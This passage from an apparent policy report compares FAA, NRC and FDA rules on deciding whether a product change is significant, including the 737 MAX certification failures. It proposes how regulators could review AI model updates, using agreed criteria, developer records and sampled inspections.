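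### Aircraft: the regulator decides

When a manufacturer applies to change an aircraft design, the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether the change is "significant" under federal regulation 14 CFR 21.101. If it is, the changed and affected parts must generally meet the latest safety standards. Otherwise, the manufacturer can usually rely on older ones.

A change to an aircraft is automatically significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions used to certify it. For any other change, the FAA has to consider the change together with all relevant earlier design changes. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that this is because small approved changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

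The FAA must also require a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the aircraft needs a substantially complete new investigation. On paper, the FAA's regime is the strictest of the three, because the regulator decides and the baseline takes account of a long series of changes.

The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s aircraft, went through this system, and the FAA approved it in 2017. Two then crashed, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people (Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, 2020).

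*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel of regulators called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that too few FAA specialists worked on the project and that they knew too little about the system implicated in the crashes (as reported by Insurance Journal, 2019). The panel also saw signs of "undue pressures" from Boeing on employees whom the FAA had authorised to sign off design changes. The decision was therefore less independent than the regulation suggests, because some of the people making it worked for Boeing.

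According to FlightGlobal, the panel also urged the FAA to reconsider whether aircraft like the 737 MAX should need entirely new certificates. In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to revise its policy on changed products. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) was part of that work.

| Regime | Who writes the criterion? | Who applies it first? | What happens if the change meets it? | Who can check a "not significant" decision? |
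|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The NRC | The operator | The operator needs a licence amendment before the change | NRC inspectors, from a sample of written records |
| Medical devices | The FDA | The manufacturer | The FDA must clear the device before sale | FDA investigators, who can ask for the records |
| Aircraft | The FAA | The FAA, on the manufacturer's application | Newer safety standards generally apply | The FAA makes the decision itself |

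### What carries over to AI models

Developers can reasonably argue that prior approval of every update would be too slow, but that argument doesn't work against keeping records. A reactor operator screens more than one change a day and writes down its reasons, in more detail for changes that matter more to safety. An AI developer that ships a new version every week would record about 50 decisions a year. Counting every edit to a system prompt would add many more, but most of those entries could be one sentence long.

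**Agreed criteria.** The nuclear criteria work because the operator has an approved document that lists the accidents to compare a change with. The EU Code's Model Report is the closest equivalent for AI, although no official approves it. A report under California or New York law contains much less. AI developers also can't estimate how often a rare catastrophe would occur, as reactor engineers try to do. But several of the criteria could be adapted:

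| Nuclear criterion | A possible version for AI models |
|---|---|
| More than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a known accident | The model gives dangerous help more often, or succeeds at more hacking tasks |
| More than a minimal increase in the consequences | The model can now act on outside systems, so a mistake does more damage |
| An accident of a different type | A new tool or ability creates a way to cause harm that the last assessment did not consider |
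| Exceeding a design limit | The model enters a higher risk tier |
| A different method of evaluation | The developer shows that the risk is unchanged by using a new test |

The last row matters because a company could hide a gain by switching to an easier test. Developers replace their tests often, usually for good reasons. The NRC cited San Onofre's operator for changing the computer program it used for some calculations without properly considering whether that was a new method. For AI, it would be enough to require the developer to run both the old and new versions of the model on the new test.

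**Inspectors with expertise** are what AI regulators most obviously lack. The NRC has inspectors based at nuclear plants, but its Inspector General still found their training on this rule inadequate. The FAA had decades of experience with the 737 but too few specialists. New York's new office made its first full-time appointment in September 2026, and California has no office for the job. The EU's AI Office can at least have a model evaluated, but it would have to decide which updates are worth evaluating.

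All three older regimes begin with an official approval, so a regulator that disagrees with a company's judgment about a change can refuse to extend the approval to the changed product. AI developers in these jurisdictions don't need approval to release a general-purpose model, so any disagreement would usually emerge after customers had the update. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can undo a bad update much faster than a power company can replace a steam generator. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. Reviewing decisions after release is therefore more defensible for AI models than for reactors, except when the developer has published the weights.

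### Dividing the decision

The evidence from these regimes favours dividing the decision. A regulator would write the criterion, the developer would apply it first and record its reasons, and inspectors would check a sample of its decisions. Giving the whole decision to a regulator did not prevent the 737 MAX disaster, and an AI regulator would start with far less expertise than the FAA. Letting the developer write the criterion, as California does, leaves inspectors without a standard to check against.

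A regulator could combine this approach with the legislature's numerical threshold by treating some changes as automatically material, as the FAA does. The list might include any new tool that lets a model act on other systems, any loosening of a safeguard that the last report relied on, entry into a higher risk tier, and further training above a fixed share of the original compute. The threshold would cover large training runs, and the other items would cover many updates that use no training compute. New York's office could probably adopt such a list by regulation, but California would need a new statute.

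The baseline should follow the aviation rule, under which the FAA has to consider all relevant earlier changes together. The nuclear rule treats the safety report as including changes that the operator has already made under the rule. Read literally, this allows a series of increases that are each minimal compared with the one before. The EU Code's comparison between "similarly safe" models has the same weakness.

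Planned-change approval would suit routine updates. A developer could describe a year of monthly training runs, the tests it will run on each, and the results that would make it stop. It could then release each update without a new filing as long as the results stayed within the plan. This approach would have worked for the last of Larkfield's six cases, the series of ten small monthly releases. It would work less well for fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, since a plan can only include tests for problems that someone expected.

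Someone also has to read the records. If San Onofre's two reactors were changed at the average rate, the plant produced about 2,850 screenings in the three years between routine inspections, and the inspectors sampled 35 items, or about 1 in 80. But an inspector could read every significant decision that an AI developer makes in a year, if the developer filed them and the inspector understood the tests. Illinois won't start its compliance audits until 2028, but an auditor could begin earlier with a narrower job, such as rerunning the safety tests on five updates that a developer had called immaterial.
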